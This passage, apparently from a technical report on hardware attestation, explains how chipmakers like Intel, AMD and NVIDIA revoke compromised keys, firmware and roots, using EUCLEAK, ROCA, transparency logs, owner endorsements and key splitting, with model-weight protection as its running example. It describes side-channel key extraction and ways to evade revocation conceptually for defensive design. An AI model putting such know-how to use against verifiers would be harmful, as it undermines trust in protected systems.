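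Holders could renew their cards at home with a card reader or at a police service point. About 180,000 had done so by the Thursday after the suspension, 144,500 of them remotely, according to ERR News' *Ratas*. About 18,000 older cards could not be renewed remotely. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) put the total renewed after a month at around 330,000, less than half of the affected cards. Documents signed earlier stayed valid because Estonian signatures carry a timestamp, which can prove that someone signed before the flaw became known.

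RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) attributes the limited disruption to remote updates and to Estonia's choice to suspend certificates where other countries revoked them. It also notes that the official notification channels had failed, and that a country cannot fully repair technology it buys rather than makes. RIA estimated that at least a billion chips worldwide were affected, in identity documents from at least ten other countries as well as in computers and access cards. Nemec and colleagues had more cautiously estimated at least tens of millions of devices, and had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys when they announced the flaw.

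ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* reported that Estonia's former president had complained that other governments were keeping quiet about their own cards. Spain had deactivated certificates on cards made since April 2015, perhaps 17 million of them.

### EUCLEAK: a leak in the signing code

Nemec and colleagues had suggested elliptic-curve keys as one way to avoid ROCA, and had found no fault in how Infineon's library generated them. But the code that signed with those keys had a different flaw, which Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published on 3 September 2024 as *EUCLEAK*.

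The flaw exposed the secret random number used in each ECDSA signature, which is enough to work out the private key, as in TEE.fail. Signing requires this number's inverse, which Infineon's library calculated with a procedure whose running time depended on its input. The library first multiplied the secret number by a random 32-bit mask to hide it.

Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during signing and recovered the masked number from the timing. A 32-bit mask has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each candidate gives a possible private key, which the attacker can check against the public key.

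Roche worked out the method on an old programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, then extracted a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. The measurements take a few minutes but require physical access to the device and expensive equipment. ROCA threatened far more people because attackers could exploit it without either.

NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. It affected every existing version of Infineon's cryptographic library, including those in all the company's TPMs. NinjaLab demonstrated the full attack only on the YubiKey and had not checked whether it worked on passports, cryptocurrency wallets or cars that use the same chips.

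Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had replaced Infineon's library with its own in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so a device sold with an earlier version keeps the flaw permanently. Another manufacturer, Swissbit, listed its iShield Key 1 as affected before firmware 3.35.0 in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024). Certification had missed the flaw in Infineon's library. Infineon had a patch when NinjaLab published, but the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, and waiting for certification could delay the repair.

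Infineon's TPMs are still trust anchors in new products. Infineon (2026) announced that one of them would store keys and attest to the software on Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. The announcement cites FIPS and Common Criteria certification, which the chips with the ROCA flaw also had.

A verifier can check a public key for ROCA but not for EUCLEAK, because an elliptic-curve public key does not show whether the chip leaks when it signs. The verifier instead has to reject the affected chip models and library versions, and it depends on the manufacturer to disclose which ones they are.

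## How a chip key, an intermediate or a root is revoked

A vendor revokes something it has certified by publishing signed data that verifiers use to reject it. This takes effect for every relying party at once, though a relying party can also refuse an affected chip model on its own. Revoking a compromised key higher in the certificate chain removes trusted status from more machines that were not compromised.

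### One Intel chip

Intel publishes three certificate revocation lists (CRLs). The Platform and Processor intermediates each sign one for the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certificates they issued, and the SGX root signs one for the certificates directly below it. Each entry identifies a certificate by its serial number, so a verifier can reject one chip and still accept the others. Intel certifies a separate PCK for each patch level, so fully revoking a chip may take several entries.

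Intel used the Platform list after TEE.fail built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. In a forum notice, Intel asked verifiers to make sure their copy of the list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack was disclosed. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's attestations.

The bot came with a sample verification tool that used a stored copy of the old list, and Intel warned that this tool would keep accepting the fakes. Any verifier with a stored list has the same problem until it downloads a new one. In Intel's sample data, a list is due for renewal after 30 days, so a verifier that fetched its copy on 8 November and waited until the list was due could have accepted the bot's quotes until early December. A dishonest cloud operator who runs the local cache could also hold back the new list. In the running example,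 the company's key server should therefore download the list directly from Intel shortly before it releases the key to the model weights.

Intel knew which key to revoke because the researchers had made their attack public. For other cases, Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it to its product security team.

It is less clear what Intel offers the owner of a machine whose PCK has leaked. In a post on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a customer called Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take, and whether an owner could lock a server away and then restore trust in it. Elod pointed out that a thief could extract a processor's key months or years before the next owner installs the processor. The post had no reply in late November 2025.

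Intel's other documents suggest a partial answer. A factory reset of SGX on a multi-socket server creates new random platform keys and therefore a new PCK. The owner could move the server to a guarded room, reset it and register it again, but would also have to get Intel to revoke the stolen key, whose certificate would otherwise remain valid. A single-socket server derives its PCK from its fuses, and Intel lists the key fuses among the few parts of the TCB that nobody can change after manufacture. Its owner would have to wait for an update that raises a security version number (SVN).

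### One AMD chip

AMD's revocation list cannot single out one chip. AMD's specification gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so an entry for that number would cover every chip in the product line. The list also comes from the ARK, which issues the ASK's certificate, not the chips' certificates. AMD does not state this limit, but it follows from these two facts.

AMD can revoke its two kinds of intermediate separately. Google's library for checking AMD reports, documented on pkg.go.dev, uses one revocation list address for the ARK and ASK and another for the intermediate that certifies cloud providers' shared keys.

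AMD could shut out a single chip by having its Key Distribution Service (KDS) refuse to issue certificates for it, as the service already does for chip identifiers that don't exist. This would stop someone who stole the chip's key only at key servers that download each certificate from AMD themselves. At other servers, a thief who had saved a certificate beforehand could send it along with a forged report for up to seven years. A relying party that knows which chip is affected can also block the chip's identifier in its own verifier, because AMD's signature ties the identifier to the key.

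AMD has not announced any revocations for the seeds that researchers extracted from Milan processors. Its reply to the researchers, printed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, does not mention any, and neither does its brief on the bootloader attack.

Someone has to bring the revocation list to verifiers that have no internet connection. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, from Anjuna, a vendor of confidential computing software, instructs the administrator to load the list into the verifier's cache by hand. The chip's certificates can accompany the attestation report because they do not go out of date the way the list does.

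### One NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's OCSP server reports a certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Under the OCSP standard, "unknown" means the server has no record of the certificate. A key server should treat "unknown" as a failure, because a forged certificate with an invented serial number ought to get that response.

NVIDIA's interface documentation doesn't specify what a verifier should do when it cannot reach the server. If the verifier accepts the GPU anyway, an attacker with a revoked GPU and control of the host's network can evade revocation by blocking the query. If it refuses, an outage at NVIDIA stops the company from starting new servers. On the isolated machine described earlier, the check by NVIDIA's local verifier failed once the request timed out. A key server can reduce the effect of an outage by caching recent answers. If these are valid for one day, like NVIDIA's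 sample answer, the key server could keep working through an outage of several hours, but it could also accept a newly revoked GPU for up to a day.

The OCSP server's own certificate is harder to revoke. The one in NVIDIA's sample ran for three years, to 31 October 2026, and contains the "OCSP No Check" extension, so clients do not check whether it has been revoked. Without this rule, a client would need a second OCSP response to trust the first. But if someone had stolen the server's signing key, NVIDIA could not have used the OCSP service to warn verifiers before the certificate expired.

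### One firmware version

Vendors more often need to withdraw trust from a firmware release with a flaw in it. Intel calls its procedure TCB recovery. Intel releases fixed components with higher SVNs, issues new PCK certificates for machines that install them, and publishes new tables in which the old patch level no longer counts as up to date. It numbers each recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates of the latest three in its list:

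| Recovery | Tables with the "early" setting | Tables with the default setting |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In March 2026, a verifier on the default setting was three recoveries behind. Recovery 21 fixes out-of-bounds reads and writes in the TDX module, and verifiers on the default setting will keep accepting machines without those fixes until February 2027.

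Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, writes that valid tables were once at most six weeks apart. But Intel kept an outdated table valid for up to six months after the March 2024 recovery, and for 12 months after the November 2024 recovery. A verifier that relied only on Intel's signatures could not tell an old valid table from a new one, so an operator could postpone updates for a year and hand over the older table. Beekman's company, Fortanix, sells verification software and had raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

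Intel responded in 2025 by publishing a signed list of recent recovery numbers, which a verifier can compare with the number in its table. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* why Intel also lets verifiers request a table by its number. If two recoveries happen within a year, the "early" option returns the table for the second and "standard" returns the table for the recovery before the first, so a data centre that had installed only the first had no matching table.

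Operators need time because some fixes require them to interrupt customers' work. Intel's guidance describes several kinds:

| What needs updating | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| TDX module | Load the new module while virtual machines run, if the hypervisor supports this; otherwise restart the server |
| Microcode that the operating system can load, for SGX | Stop every enclave, update the recorded security version and start the enclaves again; without operating-system support, restart the server |
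| Microcode that only the motherboard firmware can load | Install new firmware from the server's manufacturer and restart |
| Authenticated Code Module, an Intel-signed program that runs during startup | Install new firmware from the manufacturer and do a full cold restart |

For the last two kinds, the operator has to wait for the server's manufacturer as well as Intel. Multi-socket servers also have to send Intel an updated manifest when their platform keys change. A machine may still count as out of date after a recovery, in which case Intel's *Encountered Error* advises customers to install the newest motherboard firmware and reset SGX to its factory state.

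A mistake in one of Intel's tables affects every verifier that uses it. After Intel updated its services in mid-May 2025, its tables for recovery 19 required new motherboard firmware for one flaw, when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, called this "over-enforcing" and attributed it to an implementation oversight. The error affected the customers trying hardest to keep up, those who had asked for the "early" tables or for number 19. Customers on the default setting would not have noticed it.

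Intel also uses the tables to retire old processors. When a product reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for flaws. According to Intel, verifiers that request the newest tables get no positive result for that product from the next recovery onward, whatever updates its owner has installed.

AMD has no equivalent of these tables, but operators have to do similar work. AMD told them to update the motherboard firmware and restart so that its fix for the EntrySign microcode flaw would show in attestation reports. Some machines also needed new SEV firmware.

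### Why a higher version does not shut out a stolen seed

Raising the security version number (SVN) shuts out an attacker who got in through old firmware, because AMD derives each version's seed by hashing the seed of the next newer version, and nobody can reverse the hash. An attacker who has the root seed can compute the seed for every version, so no minimum version keeps them out.

The same is true of Intel's provisioning secret, from which Intel derives the PCK for every patch level. Someone who had that secret for a single-socket chip could derive the new PCK after each recovery as easily as Intel does. A thief who took only a finished PCK, as in the TEE.fail attack, can no longer forge attestations once verifiers require the next patch level, unless they still have the machine and can repeat the extraction.

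Once a chip's root seed is stolen, the remaining remedy is to reject the chip. Intel can do that with its revocation lists. For AMD chips, each relying party has to block the chip or stop accepting the product line.

### An intermediate key

When a vendor revokes an intermediate, every certificate it signed becomes invalid. One entry on the Milan revocation list would make verifiers reject every report signed with a Milan processor's VCEK. Intel has only two intermediates for chips, so revoking one would make attestation fail for either all single-socket or all multi-socket SGX and TDX machines, whatever their generation.

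The SGX root has to revoke a compromised intermediate, because Intel's intermediates sign their own lists of revoked chips. A thief with the Platform intermediate's private key could issue a new, empty list, making the chips on the old list appear valid again. A verifier is protected only if it also downloads the list that the root signs.

Revoking an intermediate does not affect the chips' own keys, so honest machines could recover without new hardware. Intel or AMD would create a new intermediate and use it to certify the same chip keys again. AMD's service already makes certificates on request, so it could begin at once, though cloud providers would have to replace every stored certificate. Recovery would be harder for multi-socket Intel servers whose owners chose indirect registration, because Intel keeps no platform keys for them and every owner would have to send the manifest again.

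NVIDIA's GPUs supply their own identity certificates, so if NVIDIA revoked a provisioner's key, it would have to deliver a new certificate to each affected GPU or change verifiers to look for it elsewhere. Until then, genuine GPUs would fail the same checks as forged ones. Estonia could suspend 760,000 identity-card certificates at once partly because many holders could renew theirs from home. A chipmaker would need an equally quick way to renew certificates.

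### A root key

A vendor cannot revoke a root key with a signed list. The verifier accepts the root without further proof, so a thief with its private key could sign a newer list that omits the root. Intel's and AMD's root certificates are valid for decades, so waiting for them to expire does not help either.

Verifiers therefore have to get a new root some other way, normally through a software update. Intel would release a new version of its verification library with the root's public key built in, and companies that wrote their own verifiers would have to change the key by hand. In a planned change, a vendor can have verifiers accept both roots while it issues new certificates, then drop the old one. After a theft, forged certificates pass for as long as a verifier accepts the old root. If a company deletes that root from its key server at once, the server rejects every genuine machine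 that does not yet have a certificate under the new one.

A relying party can make this change without touching a chip. Keys that the chip itself checks are harder to revoke, because their hashes are in read-only memory or fuses. Shen and Qin's map of Milan's fuses includes bits labelled for revoking three numbered public keys and one custom key, each stored in triplicate. The labels suggest that AMD could revoke a leaked firmware signing key with an update that burns one of these bits, provided that the chip already recognises another AMD key. That would protect servers whose owners install the update, but an attacker would not burn the fuse on their own processor, and its reports would look the same as anyone else's.

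### Microsoft's replacement of its Secure Boot certificates

The best large-scale example of a root change is a planned one in the PC industry. Microsoft has certificates from 2011 both on Secure Boot's list of approved signers and among the keys that can change that list. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, those keys can also change a list of forbidden startup software.

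| Certificate | What it is for | Expired in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden software | 24 June |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Other companies' startup software | 27 June |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | The Windows boot program | 19 October |

Microsoft began installing replacement Secure Boot certificates, dated 2023, about two years before the first deadline. It delivered most of them through ordinary Windows updates, but some PCs first needed new firmware from their manufacturer. In *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (Help Net Security, 2026), Microsoft's Nuno Costa called the update "one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across the Windows ecosystem" and said it covered millions of device configurations.

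The work was unfinished when the first certificate expired. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reported that most supported PCs qualified for the automatic update by June, but a meaningful number still showed a warning when the deadline passed. In July Microsoft paused the update on some models because of known faults. HP said some of its PCs were getting stuck at the BitLocker (Windows disk encryption) screen and the new certificates could fail to install on them, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026).

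On 15 July engineers from Microsoft and the manufacturers answered administrators' questions online for 12 hours. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) describes administrators frustrated by repeated BitLocker recovery prompts and by management policies that failed without a useful error code. One older HP laptop model could get the certificates only through a manual package. Microsoft said that PCs kept in storage will receive the new certificates whenever they next connect to Windows Update.

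The rollout of the new certificates was still under way in September, and Microsoft had not published how many PCs lacked them, according to Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*. The June deadlines passed without a mass failure. After the October deadline, Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reported that PCs would continue to start normally.

PCs with expired Secure Boot certificates still start because their firmware accepts software signed under the old certificates. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the new certificates stops receiving new protection for the startup process, including additions to the list of forbidden software. It will therefore continue to trust any boot program that Microsoft bans from now on. An attestation verifier that enforces expiry dates would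 instead reject honest machines as soon as an unreplaced certificate expired.

In some respects, a chipmaker would have an easier job than Microsoft. Its root has to change only in verifiers, which are far fewer than Windows PCs, and companies that check attestation usually maintain their own software. But Microsoft had two years' notice, and nobody had stolen its old keys, so it could leave them in place on machines that weren't ready. It also had a working update service to deliver the new certificates, though that service depends on certificates too, some of which expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that administrators will need to act before then to keep some versions of Windows connected.

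### Pressure not to revoke

The immediate harm from a revocation falls mostly on the vendor's own customers, who bought genuine chips and did nothing wrong. Revocation protects relying parties, who may never have bought anything from the vendor. The vendor also has to admit publicly that a product has failed.

Intel says the 12-month gap between its tables gives customers choice and flexibility. Beekman calls it much longer than the industry's usual time for installing security fixes. Both descriptions are fair, but cloud operators get the flexibility, while a relying party that has never heard of the "update" setting takes the risk. Intel can also make money from keeping old machines acceptable, because it may offer extended servicing for a fee when it ends regular updates for a processor. Whether an ageing server can stay up to date may therefore depend on a contract.

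Revoking Milan's intermediate would not solve the problem of extracted seeds. AMD's KDS would go on certifying the same chip keys under the new intermediate, including any that attackers held, unless AMD knew which chips to leave out. To be sure of excluding every stolen key, AMD would have to end attestation for a whole generation of servers that cloud providers still rent out. AMD gave a technical reason for taking no action on the fuse attack, and nothing on record shows that commercial concerns decided the matter, but a stricter response would have been very expensive.

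Relying parties face the same pressure, as the services in the SGX.fail study did when they kept admitting outdated machines. If a key server enforces every revocation, there will sometimes be no machine it can release keys to. The company that runs it has to decide in advance whether to wait in that case or accept a revoked machine.

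## Public logs, owner endorsement and other checks on the chipmaker

Revocation can begin only after someone notices that a key is being misused. A single key server cannot detect the misuse, because a forged certificate with a valid signature looks the same as a real one. Outsiders could detect it by monitoring everything a chipmaker signs. Relying parties could also require a second signature, from the machine's owner or another vendor, so that an attacker could not succeed with a stolen chipmaker key alone.

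### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but cannot otherwise change without detection. Companies that certify websites already submit their certificates to such logs, and Chrome and Safari reject certificates without evidence of submission. In September 2015, Google searched the logs and found that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

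The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. Suppose the log has eight certificates, whose hashes are *a* to *h*. The operator hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left:

top hash = H( H( H(a, b), H(c, d) ), H( H(e, f), H(g, h) ) )

Changing any certificate changes the top hash, which the operator signs and publishes.

An inclusion proof shows that one certificate is in the tree. For the third certificate, the operator supplies *d*, H(a, b) and the combined hash of the last four certificates. The verifier hashes the third certificate to get *c*, combines it with those three values in order, and compares the result with the signed top hash. A proof needs three hashes for eight entries, and each further hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. A proof for a million entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

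A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose someone saved the top hash when the log had four certificates, and it now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of the four new ones. If hashing the saved value together with this one gives the current top hash, the first four entries have not changed. Proofs for other log sizes take a few more hashes.

These proofs do not show whether an entry is legitimate, so the log also needs monitors, which are programs that download every entry and look for ones that should not exist. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing verifiers one that contains a forged certificate and monitors one that does not. Each tree would pass its own proofs, but verifiers and monitors can detect the deception by comparing the top hashes they have received. They can also require independent witnesses to sign each top hash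 after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed.

Some logs first return a signed promise to add an entry later. Apple lets the logs in its website-certificate programme take up to 24 hours to add the entry. A thief could take a company's model weights in that time, so a key server should require an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is already in the log.

### What a log of chipmakers' signatures would catch

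Google could recognise the false certificate because it knew which certificates it had ordered. If verifiers required every chip certificate to be in a log, a thief with AMD's intermediate key would have to log each forgery. But nobody outside AMD knows which chip identifiers AMD has assigned, so outsiders would be unable to tell an invented chip's identifier from the millions of real ones.

A forged certificate for a real chip would be easier to find. A chip has exactly one VCEK for each combination of firmware versions, so any monitor could detect the forgery from two log entries with the same identifier and versions but different public keys. Verifiers could push thieves towards forging certificates for real chips by accepting only chips on a cloud provider's list, which would not include an invented chip. A monitor might still find the forgery only after the key server had released the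 weights.

Reference values are better suited to a log because there are few of them and their publisher knows them all. Suppose a thief with Intel's TCB signing key wants to give one customer a false table. If the customer's key server requires an inclusion proof, the thief has to publish the table in the log, where Intel would see a table it had not issued. The log would also list every edition in order, making it harder for a cloud operator to pass off an old table as the newest.

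A firmware log would catch less, because the chip does not check it. A thief who had AMD's firmware signing key could leave altered firmware out of the log, and the chip would give it the same VCEK as the genuine release with that version number, so the key server could not tell the two apart. If AMD hashed the firmware's code into the chip's keys, as in DICE, the thief would need a new certificate for the altered firmware, which a certificate log could expose.

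No log would reveal a copied device secret, because someone who extracted a Milan processor's root seed, or copied AMD's store of seeds, would sign with keys that AMD had certified legitimately. A log would not reveal DDRop either, since a genuine chip signs the false measurement.

A public log of chip certificates would be small enough to be practical. Ten million chips with ten patch levels each would produce 100 million entries, and an inclusion proof would need 27 hashes. But competitors could learn from the log how many processors a vendor had sold, and attackers would see how quickly owners installed updates.

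### Logging by chipmakers in 2026

As far as their public documentation shows, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not supply inclusion proofs with their certificates or reference values. AMD does not store the VCEK certificates it issues, so it would have to start keeping a record of them before it could supply proofs. Intel's signed list of TCB recovery numbers helps verifiers notice an old table, but someone with the signing key could give one customer a different list. NVIDIA tells users to check the reference values for its network devices against a certificate at a public address, but a false file signed with the genuine key would pass this check.

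The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has designed a general log for claims about products. A company signs a statement, such as the hash of a firmware release, and registers it with a log service. The service returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof, and the company distributes the receipt with the statement. A verifier can then check both without going online, which would suit isolated sites. The service does not establish that the statement is true. NVIDIA's network reference values already use COSE, the signature format SCITT is built on, so logging them should not require a new format.

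Outsiders also can't learn what firmware does from a published hash. Google Cloud publishes the boot firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs the measurements. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google does not publish the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the binary. They can confirm which binary is running but have to reverse engineer it to look for a back door.

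### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple made a public log part of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which it announced in 2024 to process AI requests too demanding for its customers' devices. Apple designed the chips and the software and operates the service, so customers depend on one company for all three. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how outsiders can check some of the company's work.

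Apple records the measurements of all code that runs on Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers in a public, append-only log. A customer's device encrypts the key for its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. If Apple ran different software on a genuine server, it would have to add that software's measurements to the log, or devices would refuse to send data to the server.

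Apple also publishes the software itself, but it may do so up to 90 days after a release enters the log. A device could therefore trust a malicious release for weeks before researchers could examine it. Apple could not substitute a harmless version afterwards, because that version's measurement would not match the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools that let outsiders list the releases and check the log's consistency. Outsiders have to study most of the code in binary form, since Apple promised source code only for some security-critical parts.

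The software log cannot show whether a server is genuine, so Apple has a separate procedure for hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and checks the server again at the data centre. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's keys only after these checks. It also publishes independent auditors' reports on the procedure, but the reports do not assess the performance or integrity of its AI services.

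An observer makes it harder for Apple's staff to certify a server that does not exist, but would not detect someone using a copied certificate-signing key elsewhere. Apple uses other measures to limit the damage from a single compromised server. The metadata that routes each request contains no personally identifiable information. The request can contain personal data, but it travels encrypted through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and only a small subset of the servers can decrypt it. An attacker with one server's key therefore cannot choose whose requests to read. These measures would not protect model weights, because every server that runs a model needs the same weights.

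In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips, so it had to account for other companies' keys. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple also requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, to attest the software of any component that could leak user data if compromised.

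InfoQ (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of verification, but Apple's own wording applies the rule only to software attestation. Apple did not specify which two roots cover which component or whether outsiders can read the hardware ledger. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish more detail later in the year.

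### A signature from the machine's owner

A key server can also require evidence that a chip belongs to a particular cloud provider or other owner. AMD's VLEK provides limited evidence of this, because its certificate identifies the provider. However, AMD issues that certificate and holds the seeds from which the key is derived, and Sakurai reads AMD's documents as reserving the VLEK for cloud providers.

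Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), lets the owner sign. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define the format:

1. The owner reads the server's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which the server generates when it first starts and which Intel includes in the PCK certificate.
2. The owner, or someone acting for it, signs a statement that contains the PIID and the owner's name, preferably an internet domain such as "csp.example".
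3. The key server checks the quote as usual, verifies the signature on the statement and compares the two PIIDs.

The key server has to get the signer's root certificate separately, because Intel provides no common root for endorsements. It must also check that the signer may act for the named owner, since the format allows the signer and owner to be different parties.

Withdrawing an endorsement is difficult because the format has no way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, with renewal when Intel performs a TCB recovery. When a server changes hands, they recommend a factory reset of SGX, which gives the server a new PIID that does not match the old endorsement.

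Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a reset as effectively nullifying the old endorsement, which is true for a buyer who extracts a key after the reset. But a thief who copied the PCK before the reset still has the old key, its certificate and the matching endorsement. A key server that accepts an endorsement sent with the quote would approve the thief's quotes until Intel revoked the certificate or the endorsement expired. The server can avoid this by fetching the owner's current list of endorsements itself.

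According to Benny_Intel, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, the first release of Intel's generator could only extract identifiers, but by July 2026 Intel had tools that could also create and check endorsements. Cloud support was patchy in the first half of that year. According to the Ethereum forum post, Google did not then sign any statement that a TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in its data centres, though it was reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure supplied such evidence, but on its TDX machines the processor's launch measurement covered Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's image.

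Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors, using ordinary certificates under the owner's own root. Unlike POE, TEE Anchor has a revocation list that the owner controls, so the owner can exclude a compromised machine without waiting for the chipmaker. Sakurai measured a prototype:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Extra check on a TDX quote | 5.2 ms (36% more than ordinary verification) |
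| Extra check on an SGX quote | 5.5 ms (4.5% more) |
| Consulting the owner's revocation list | Under 1 ms |
| Registering a machine | 5.7–7.1 ms |

The percentage is lower for SGX because the ordinary check in that test included a call to a remote Microsoft service. The AMD check took less than 10 ms. The Arm figures came from an emulator because no production hardware was available.

Data Center Execution Assurance, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, links the TEE's report to a physical or virtual TPM on the same machine, so that a verifier can detect evidence combined from two machines. The design can also check the host's software, but producing the TPM's signed report takes about 300 ms for a virtual TPM and 550 ms for a physical one. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared, append-only registry that matches chips to physical locations. Members may have to see a machine in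 person, and a majority must approve each addition. This takes more work than signing a certificate, but customers do not have to rely on the owner's word alone.

### Why the owner's signature does not stop a dishonest vendor

Owner endorsement stops someone who extracts a PCK from a second-hand Xeon, because Intel's certificate ties that key to a machine that the cloud provider has not endorsed. But a thief with Intel's Platform intermediate key could issue a new certificate that pairs an endorsed machine's identifier with their own key. The identifiers are not secret, because certificates and endorsements contain them. The provider's endorsement would still be true and would match the forged certificate. Intel, or anyone with its store of device secrets, could also sign with the endorsed machine's real key.

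Owners could close part of this gap by signing the chip's public key as well as its identifier. A forged certificate would then fail because it would contain a different key, though someone who had copied the device secrets could still pass. Sakurai considered endorsing the key in place of the identifier but decided against it because the keys change with every security update, and the owner would have to issue new certificates each time. TEE Anchor's certificates include the public key, but verifiers ignore it. For a company that guards valuable model weights on a few hundred servers, the extra work after each update seems worthwhile. An NVIDIA GPU's identity key never changes, so one signature would last for the life of the chip.

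None of these signatures would expose a back door built into the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips. They count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the chip. Their open research tasks include comparing a scan of a chip's layout with its design files.

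### Dividing a signing key

A chipmaker could divide its signing key among several people, sites or companies so that none of them has all of it. This is simple with RSA, the algorithm behind AMD's root and intermediate keys. An RSA signature on a prepared message *m* is m^d mod N, where *d* is the private key. Three holders can each keep one of three random-looking numbers that add up to *d*. Each raises *m* to the power of their own number, and they multiply the results:

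m^d₁ × m^d₂ × m^d₃ = m^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = m^d (mod N)

The result is an ordinary signature, so existing chips and verifiers would accept it. In this simple version, a thief would need all three numbers, but losing one would make the key unusable, so practical schemes let a subset sign, such as any three of five holders. Signing with a divided key takes more communication for Intel's ECDSA keys, because the signature formula includes the inverse of a secret random number that no holder may know in full.

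Dividing a key inside one company protects against a burglar or a corrupt employee, but not against the company's management or a government that can compel it. Giving a share of the key to another company would protect against those threats only if that company checked each request. AMD's Key Distribution Service signs certificates on demand, and an outside holder that approved every request automatically would not stop an intruder from obtaining a false one. To check certificate requests, the holder would need its own list of the chips AMD had made, and to check firmware, it would need the source code and a way to rebuild the exact file.

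Dividing the certificate key would also leave the device secrets where they are. AMD's service almost certainly uses a stored secret to calculate each chip's public key. Several companies could calculate that public key jointly through multi-party computation, in which each works on its share of the data without seeing the rest. However, each certificate would require hundreds of SHA-384 hashes, and computing them jointly would be much slower than computing them directly.

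### Requiring two vendors

A key server could require attestation from two vendors' TEEs before releasing a secret. The benefit depends on what each vendor's hardware measures. On a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, each report covers a different part of the machine, so a thief who can forge either one may get the weights. If each vendor's keys had a 1% chance of compromise, the combined risk would be about 2%. If both vendors' chips measured the same software, the thief would have to forge both reports, and the risk would fall to 0.01% if the two failures were independent. Apple's two-root rule appears to work this way.

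Two attestation reports do not keep data secret from a machine that already has it. The Ethereum forum post explains that adding operators improves the integrity of a computation, because one honest operator can spot a wrong result, but weakens confidentiality, because the secret can leak from any operator that has it.

The company in the running example could instead split the weights' decryption key *K* into two values that are each useless alone:

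K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

*K₁* is random, and *K₂* is *K* combined with *K₁* bit by bit. A key server in an Intel TEE stores *K₁*, and another in an AMD TEE stores *K₂*. Someone who broke into the Intel server would learn nothing about *K*. But the GPU server needs both values to decrypt the weights, so an attacker who could fake its attestation would receive both. Keeping the values apart throughout would require running the model with multi-party computation. According to the post, this increases latency and network traffic and reduces throughput, and the effect would be severe for a large model.

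The vendors' failures are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Intel's and AMD's servers both use deterministic memory encryption, so an interposer can extract secrets from virtual machines on either. A cloud provider that hosts both kinds of server has physical access to both, and a flaw in software that runs on both would be present on each.

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Apple are all American companies, so one government could put legal pressure on any pair of them. The post speculates that the United States could obtain device keys from a processor vendor with a national security letter, a demand for records that usually forbids the recipient to disclose it. Such letters cover customer records, so a demand for keys would probably need another legal basis. A company could require attestation from two vendors in different jurisdictions, but it would have few to choose from,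 and its key server would stop releasing keys whenever either vendor's attestation service failed.
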